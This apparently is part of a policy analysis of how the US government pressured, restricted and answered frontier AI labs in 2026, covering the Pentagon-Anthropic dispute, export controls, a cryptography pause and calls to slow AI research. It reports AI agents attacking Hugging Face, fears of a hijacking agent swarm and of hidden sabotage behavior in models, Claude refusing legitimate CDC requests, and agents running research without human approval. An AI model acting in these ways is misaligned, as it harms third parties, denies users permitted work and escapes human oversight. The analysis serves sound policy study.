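Section 708 is the part of the Act most useful to labs that want to slow down together. The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Officials and companies can then draft a voluntary agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. The agreement lasts up to five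 years, and the government can then renew it.

Three labs could, for example, agree that no AI agent may start a large training run without a person's approval. If the government sponsored the agreement, section 708 could give them some of the legal protection that Amodei says labs lack. Unlike most of the Act, this section does not expire.

In a June 11 memorandum to Hegseth about weapons, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, Trump made a finding in the words that section 708 requires. The administration seems to know the procedure. But an agreement under section 708 has to help provide for national defense, so the president would need to believe that slowing the labs made the country safer. If he thought a slowdown would mainly help China, he could decline to use the section.

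### Designations, secrecy orders and emergency powers

A supply-chain-risk designation lets officials exclude a supplier from government systems and stop other contractors from using its products in the affected work. It does not let them order the supplier to build anything or drop a safety test, so it can change a lab's research only if the lab gives in to avoid losing business.

Patent secrecy orders are weaker still. Under a 1951 law, the government can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application if publishing it would harm national security. A lab can often avoid this by not applying for a patent. An order could stop a lab from publishing a new training method, or even a safety technique that other labs could use, but it could not make the lab work faster.

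The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broad power over transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The president could use it to block a foreign investment in a lab or cut off some of its foreign customers. Since frontier labs have foreign investors, an aggressive administration might claim that the law covers more of their business. But like export controls, it is much better suited to stopping a transaction than to making a lab do good research.

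### What the Constitution would stop

In April 1952, with a steel strike approaching during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law had given him the power to seize the mills, and the Court held that his role as commander in chief did not give it to him either.

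Courts still rely on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acts against its will. A president who ordered a lab to train its next model faster, without a law authorizing the order, would probably lose in court. He would have a better chance under the Defense Production Act, because the dispute would then be about how much Congress had authorized.

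The First Amendment more clearly protects a lab that criticizes the government than one that slows down. Officials may not punish a company for its opinions, even with a power they could lawfully use for another reason. But a decision to run fewer experiments is mainly conduct rather than speech. A lab could argue that its code is speech and that the government may not compel it to write something different. Courts have protected some computer code as speech, but have not settled how far that protection extends to AI models.

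The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. This requirement does not prevent a taking that Congress has authorized. Taking a copy of a model might not cost very much, because the lab would still have the original, but an order that destroyed the lab's business could leave the government owing hundreds of billions of dollars.

Researchers have stronger protection from compulsion than their employers do. The government's power to issue priority orders does not cover employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. The government could therefore compel a lab to accept a contract but could not use that contract to keep the lab's scientists from quitting.

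### The two uses Anthropic refused

In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision.

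In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be disastrous. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

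The limits existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

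Senators Warren and Kim are Democrats on the committee that oversees the Defense Production Act. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they objected that Congress had passed the Act to mobilize resources for emergencies, not for the use Hegseth was reportedly considering.

On February 26 Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told all companies that did business with the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

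That last order could have done the most damage. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, are also military contractors. If they had obeyed, Anthropic might have been unable to train new models or serve its existing customers. A threat that severe amounts to an override. Government lawyers later conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to issue such a broad ban.

Lawfare noted at the time that the administration had apparently dropped its other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. No court in the dispute therefore got to decide whether the Act can compel a lab to supply a model on the government's terms.

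Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws. The first, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The second, from 2018, covers a wider range of government technology and refers to a risk from "any person". The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei and written the Pentagon's risk assessment, sent Amodei a draft contract and told him they were "very close here".

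### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that Congress, the courts and elected leaders already decide what the military may do, and that a software company should not be able to add its own rules. This argument applies whether or not people like the Pentagon's plans for AI. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a statement quoted by Fox News that operational control belonged to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company".

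A private veto could also cause problems during military operations. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called during an operation, which could mean negotiating in the middle of one. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in one operation. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

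He argued on technical grounds that Anthropic might change a model so that it failed when the military needed it. At first he warned that the company could do this during an operation. The evidence did not support this warning, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Government lawyers then moved to the narrower concern that Anthropic might build hidden behavior into a future version.

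This concern is more reasonable. A lab shapes a model's behavior during training, and no test can cover every situation. In 2025 Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The incident shows how a supplier's safety measures can get in the way of government work, though it was not sabotage.

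Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of trust. That may be a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to bar a defense contractor from using Claude in its accounting department.

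### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on March 9 because the two designation laws send challenges to different courts. On March 26, Lin blocked the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the danger of courts managing military purchasing during an active conflict outweighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

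On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael had attributed the supposed increase in risk partly to the company's statements to the press in his memo. The Pentagon had worked with the same contract limits for two years without reporting a supply-chain risk. Lin thought a real fear of sabotage was hard to reconcile with the threat to use the Defense Production Act, the friendly email of March 4 and later talks about Anthropic's Mythos model.

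The government could answer that a supplier can be both valuable and untrustworthy. That would explain why officials wanted Claude while worrying about depending on it, but not why they banned it at agencies with no role in national security.

Lin also found that the government had violated due process by blacklisting the company without notice or a chance to respond. Given that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the mistaken belief that it had access to deployed models. Under the 2010 law, she wrote, a supply-chain risk means something like covert sabotage, and a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work, and had relied on a risk assessment from Michael when the rules required one from the Pentagon's intelligence chief.

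Lin did not accept all of Anthropic's claims. The company had argued, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products. She rejected this because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had shown more sympathy for the Pentagon at its hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas doubted that the current model's safety settled much, because the military would soon need a very different one. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the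 designation "a spectacular overreach".

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that officials had reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covered. He considered it Hegseth's job to weigh the dangers of a new technology.

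Both rulings can stand because the cases concern different laws. But the judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin saw no basis for suspecting sabotage, while Katsas thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what might get them excluded.

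Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties.

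### Lessons for a lab that slows its research

The dispute is only indirect evidence about pressure on labs that slow their research, because a lab could train its next model more slowly and still supply the current one on whatever terms the Pentagon wanted. Removing that lab's products from military computers would not speed up its research, though officials might threaten removal as a punishment.

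The government's willingness to retaliate is more relevant. It imposed a ban across the federal government three days after the meeting with Amodei. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. A group of 38 people who work in AI told Lin's court that such punishment discouraged professional debate about the technology's dangers. Another lab might reasonably decide not to slow down, or to do so quietly.

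Courts offer a cautious lab some protection, but it could be slow and incomplete. Anthropic got an order from Lin in 17 days, while its other case took more than six months and ended in a loss. Anthropic's strongest constitutional claim depended on its public statements. If officials retaliated against a lab for stopping a training run and never mentioned its opinions, the lab would have more trouble showing that they had punished speech.

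The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could be used against some safety measures. Suppose a lab trains its model to refuse to start AI research without a person's approval, and the Pentagon wants the model to do it unattended. Officials could say that the lab designed the model to block authorized work, which is close to what Katsas thought they could reasonably fear from Anthropic. This argument would be much weaker against a lab that reviewed its own experiments slowly but sold an unrestricted model.

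Anthropic also had bargaining power that a slower lab might lose. Hegseth wanted Claude because it was very capable. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos despite the dispute, according to news reports in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Refusing two military uses did not make Anthropic's next model worse, but a lab that slows its research may eventually have a weaker model than its competitors. The government will then have less to lose by punishing it.

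## When the government itself holds AI back

National-security concerns can lead a government to slow AI down as well as speed it up. In February 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two new models off the market, and by the autumn the National Security Agency had asked several labs to stop one line of research. In the later two cases, officials were more cautious than the labs.

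### The June order

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. In May, Trump postponed a signing ceremony for an executive order because he worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a similar order on June 2.

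The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, a developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to the first "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

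On paper, this was milder than Biden's order, which had compelled companies to report their safety tests. But it offered officials a month with the model itself before customers could use it, which Biden's order had not.

### How an export rule reached a model sold at home

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by Rozenshtein, Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company did so late the same day. The government did not publish the order, but Anthropic described it as an export controls directive that cited "national security authorities",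 according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can export a technology without sending it abroad, by releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. If a firm in Texas shows controlled designs to a French engineer on a work visa, the rules treat this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The department can also send a single company a letter requiring a license, without writing a general rule. Anthropic therefore needed a license to serve foreigners even in California, and it could not serve only Americans.

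A lab could challenge this use of the law because people who ask Claude questions receive answers but never the model's weights or source code. In 2009 the department itself advised that renting out computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. The government could reply that an answer explaining how to break into a power station does transfer technology.

Anthropic had good reasons to obey first. A person who willfully breaks the export rules can face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under the Defense Production Act. Congress also exempted these controls from most of the ordinary court review of agency decisions, so they would probably be harder for a lab to challenge than the Pentagon's ban was for Anthropic in Judge Lin's court.

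Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after his department reassessed the "diversion risks", meaning the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. His letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, mentions deemed exports. The models returned on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic shut them off.

Anthropic had decided that the models were safe enough to sell, and the government overrode that decision with a stricter one. Such an order could slow research as well as sales. If officials barred a lab's own foreign employees from using a model, many researchers would lose one of their main tools.

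### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI was about to release its GPT-5.6 models when the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. The company agreed and shared the partners' names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch on June 26 "bad news". OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

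In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the new arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had already argued this at length for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But after June 12 every lab knew what the government could do to a company that displeased it, so a lab could hardly treat the next request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion from the political right on the day of OpenAI's launch.

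The administration denies that it is licensing models. The June order calls the reviews voluntary, and the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting AI model oversight (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). OpenAI did agree to the limited launch, which lasted only 12 days.

A license requirement differs from a request in what happens to a company that refuses. OpenAI did not refuse, so its case does not show which one it faced. However, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name, and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. If he is right, Conner's description is more accurate than the administration's.

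The administration may also have a legal reason to avoid the word. According to another article in Just Security, courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system unless Congress passed a law creating one or an existing law plausibly allowed it. Judges would have much less to review if the government made an informal request.

Conner worries most about abuse. A president could approve one company's model while holding back a competitor's, or give his own party early access before an election. The White House makes such abuse harder to rule out by keeping the rules secret. It finished the framework in early August but did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework covers closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and does not restrict open models after their release.

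A licensing system could help a cautious lab. If a lab wants to test each model for three weeks and every competitor has to wait 30 days for a government review, the lab can do its testing during the wait and lose no time. But the lab can count on this only if officials treat every lab alike, which it cannot check under secret rules. Chinese labs do not have to wait. RANE warns that holding back American models could therefore slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad.

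### The pause on cryptography research

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve without a key. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics of breaking encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

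VandeHei could not determine whether every lab had complied. A Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two people who said all three had paused. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had practically stopped in November.

The NSA was also considering longer-lasting measures. People in the AI industry might need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be hard on labs with many foreign researchers. One source said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it.

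In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman sounded more willing to defer, telling a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to make such decisions.

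The pause stopped research, whereas the June measures restricted finished models. It is also good evidence that Washington will sometimes accept a delay even while China is close behind. One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of this work, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

The labs also stopped during the same weeks, although they are competitors. Antitrust law did not prevent this, because each lab was responding to the same government request and needed no agreement with the others. The government can evidently arrange a joint pause quickly and without a new law.

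The government had unusual reasons to want this pause. Pausing a single field barely reduces the country's overall lead, and a newly discovered weakness is dangerous as soon as someone steals it. The NSA also breaks codes, so it benefits if nobody else knows about a weakness. Officials would not have the same reasons to support a lab that wanted to slow all its research because it no longer understood its models.

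Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Supporters of racing make much the same argument against pacing. In this case the NSA apparently thought the danger of theft mattered more, at least for a few months. That judgment makes most sense if the government uses the time to replace the weak cryptography. On December 2 it urged companies to do the same, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

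### What Congress, the states and voters want

Congress had not settled on any response. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus among members and a president who still opposed regulation. But by December, members had put forward three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

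They differ most on whether the government could limit the speed of progress:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards. It does add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A lab could still do research at any speed while it waited.
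- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly let the government set a slower pace, and it might come too late. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. Trump could also veto it, and supporters would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

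States can act sooner. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The same month, it proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. Unlike a lawsuit, monitors could catch a problem, such as a lab no longer reviewing its agents' experiments, before it caused harm.

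Voters seem to favor more caution than the White House does. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask about falling behind China, which might have changed some answers.

Campaign money has also shifted toward AI safety. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, reported no new donations in the quarter before the midterm elections. Groups that favor AI safety had meanwhile become major funders. The Democrats then won the House. People had many other reasons to vote for them, so the result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, but it gives supporters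 of these bills more control over hearings and votes.

### Dangerous capabilities or human direction?

The federal measures of 2026 mostly guard against what a model could help someone do, especially hacking and codebreaking. They do not require humans to direct a lab's research. Under the June order, a lab could let AI agents design, train and test a new model with no human review, and then volunteer the finished model for the government's cyber tests. A model that was poor at hacking might not count as a covered frontier model.

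The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, points out that the most capable models are ones that labs have just finished training and that the public does not know about. A review before release does little about these models while the lab is using them internally. By delaying the release, it may even widen the gap between internal and public models that IFP warns about.

The NSA's pause applies to research inside the lab, but it restricts only the subject of that research. A lab has to stop its work on codebreaking even if its scientists check every step, but it can continue the rest of its research even if it has handed that work to agents. The administration was willing to ask for this pause around the time that Trump was refusing to slow American AI in general. Officials' willingness to restrict a dangerous capability doesn't mean they accept that a lab may slow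 down on its own judgment.

Some newer measures come closer to protecting human direction. Trahan's bill treats recursive self-improvement as a danger in itself, and the evaluators and monitors in the SAFE AI Act and California's proposals could see how a lab works before it releases anything. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report on risks that include losing control of models, and has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could help preserve human direction if they check who approves each training run, but if they test only finished models, they will miss a lab that no longer seeks human approval.

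## The 2026 call to slow down and the White House's answer

Officials asked for the pause on cryptography research, and the labs seem to have complied. Between June and November 2026, people at the leading labs themselves asked for help slowing automated AI research as a whole. The replies are the most direct evidence so far of how the US government treats labs that want to slow down.

### What the labs asked for

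Anthropic went first, arguing in *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it. Fortune's report, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), described the essay as urging an industrywide pause, which is more than it asked for.

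According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wanted several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, another lab would take the lead, and the least careful developers might catch up.

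The next request came on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, when staff from competing labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A week later there were more than 1,300, according to a press release from a Democratic congressman who backed the statement (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

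They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One such tool might let a lab confirm, without learning a competitor's secrets, that the competitor had stopped a training run. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted only the ability to pause later.

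Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped word the statement. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the statement, warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

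On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing down now because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

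His plan has three steps, which need different amounts of government help:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside experts, such as METR's staff, the same kind of access as an employee, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and needs the government only to make other labs match it.
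2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this "will require government support" because it is legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to solve the problem of checking compliance. Only governments can do this. The incident channel that Trump and Xi set up later that month was a small move in this direction.

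Labs could therefore start on the evaluators alone, but the plan would slow the American frontier only if they also coordinated.

### Why the labs could not simply agree

The legal difficulty is mainly antitrust law. Section 1 of the 1890 Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output, such as two oil companies agreeing to pump less. Felstead, an antitrust specialist at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court could treat an agreement to stop developing models the same way.

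Even a court willing to weigh benefits might not count safety as one. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI, where a disaster could hurt millions of people who never bought anything from the labs, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that argument.

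The legal risk of a pause depends on its form. In a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, testers check new models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other labs stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, and high if the labs sign a contract to stop. The labs could also hire the same auditor and let it order the pauses, which would be easier to defend but would still let one lab's failed test hold back another's products.

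The terms that would make a pause believable, such as firm promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the labs had made an illegal agreement. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models pass certain thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act might also protect the labs. The Justice Department and the FTC could do less, but sooner, by issuing guidance that good-faith safety work will get the more lenient kind of review.

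Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. On September 18, before the government had granted any waiver, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The subscribers treated the leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an unlawful agreement, the Associated Press reported that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

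On those facts alone, the suit looks weak. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting that competitors actually agreed, not just that they behaved alike. Since 1961 the Court has also generally protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The July statement was a request of that kind.

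The suit still matters because customers brought it. Even if the government decides not to prosecute a joint slowdown, private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can also sue.

### How Trump, Sacks and two chief executives replied

Trump replied to the calls for a slowdown that "whoever wins AI wins". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that on September 29 he promised the government would neither limit the development of AI nor support calls for "guardrails", and described the contest with China as one with no "second place". With these statements he put mild pressure on the labs, urging them on without threatening anyone. He also refused to support careful labs, because a government that will not limit AI cannot hold their competitors to the same pace.

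Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, gave a more precise answer. He said that labs could slow down without anyone's permission but should not expect an antitrust waiver. The labs were already free to slow down, and had explained that they would gain little by doing so one at a time.

Refusing a waiver is defensible because competitors who meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices, and the few companies at the frontier already have a great deal of power. Felstead wants only a narrow exception, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the FTC were already holding a public inquiry into how competitors may work together, so the administration could have offered guidance without a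 waiver. Sacks may have been concerned about collusion, but he turned down the labs' request without offering them an easier legal route.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also objected to a slowdown. They are not officials, so their objections are neither tolerance nor a refusal of state support, and they put pressure on other labs only as a supplier and a competitor. Both have commercial reasons to object. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if labs trained fewer models, and Meta is trying to catch up with the leading labs, which a joint slowdown could make harder. But if the slowdown left out Meta, Meta could gain on the others. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, so a lab's senior researchers and its chief executive can evidently disagree about slowing down.

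### The September 29 accord

On September 29, Trump held a lunch for technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Rugaber and colleagues report that each company will set up "robust internal controls", hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Internal auditing seems to be the fourth layer. Some of the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

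The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it and perhaps ten people to watch over the whole effort. A company that broke its promise might embarrass itself, but a court could not punish it for violating the accord. If the company falsely told customers that it had an auditor, however, the FTC might be able to act under consumer protection law. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into "laws and regulations" over time.

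The four steps set no maximum or minimum speed of development, and they do not limit how much research AI may do. A lab could stop training for a year and still comply. It could also hand all its research to AI agents, as long as it had controls and auditors. Under the reported terms, an auditor who objected to this would only report it to the board.

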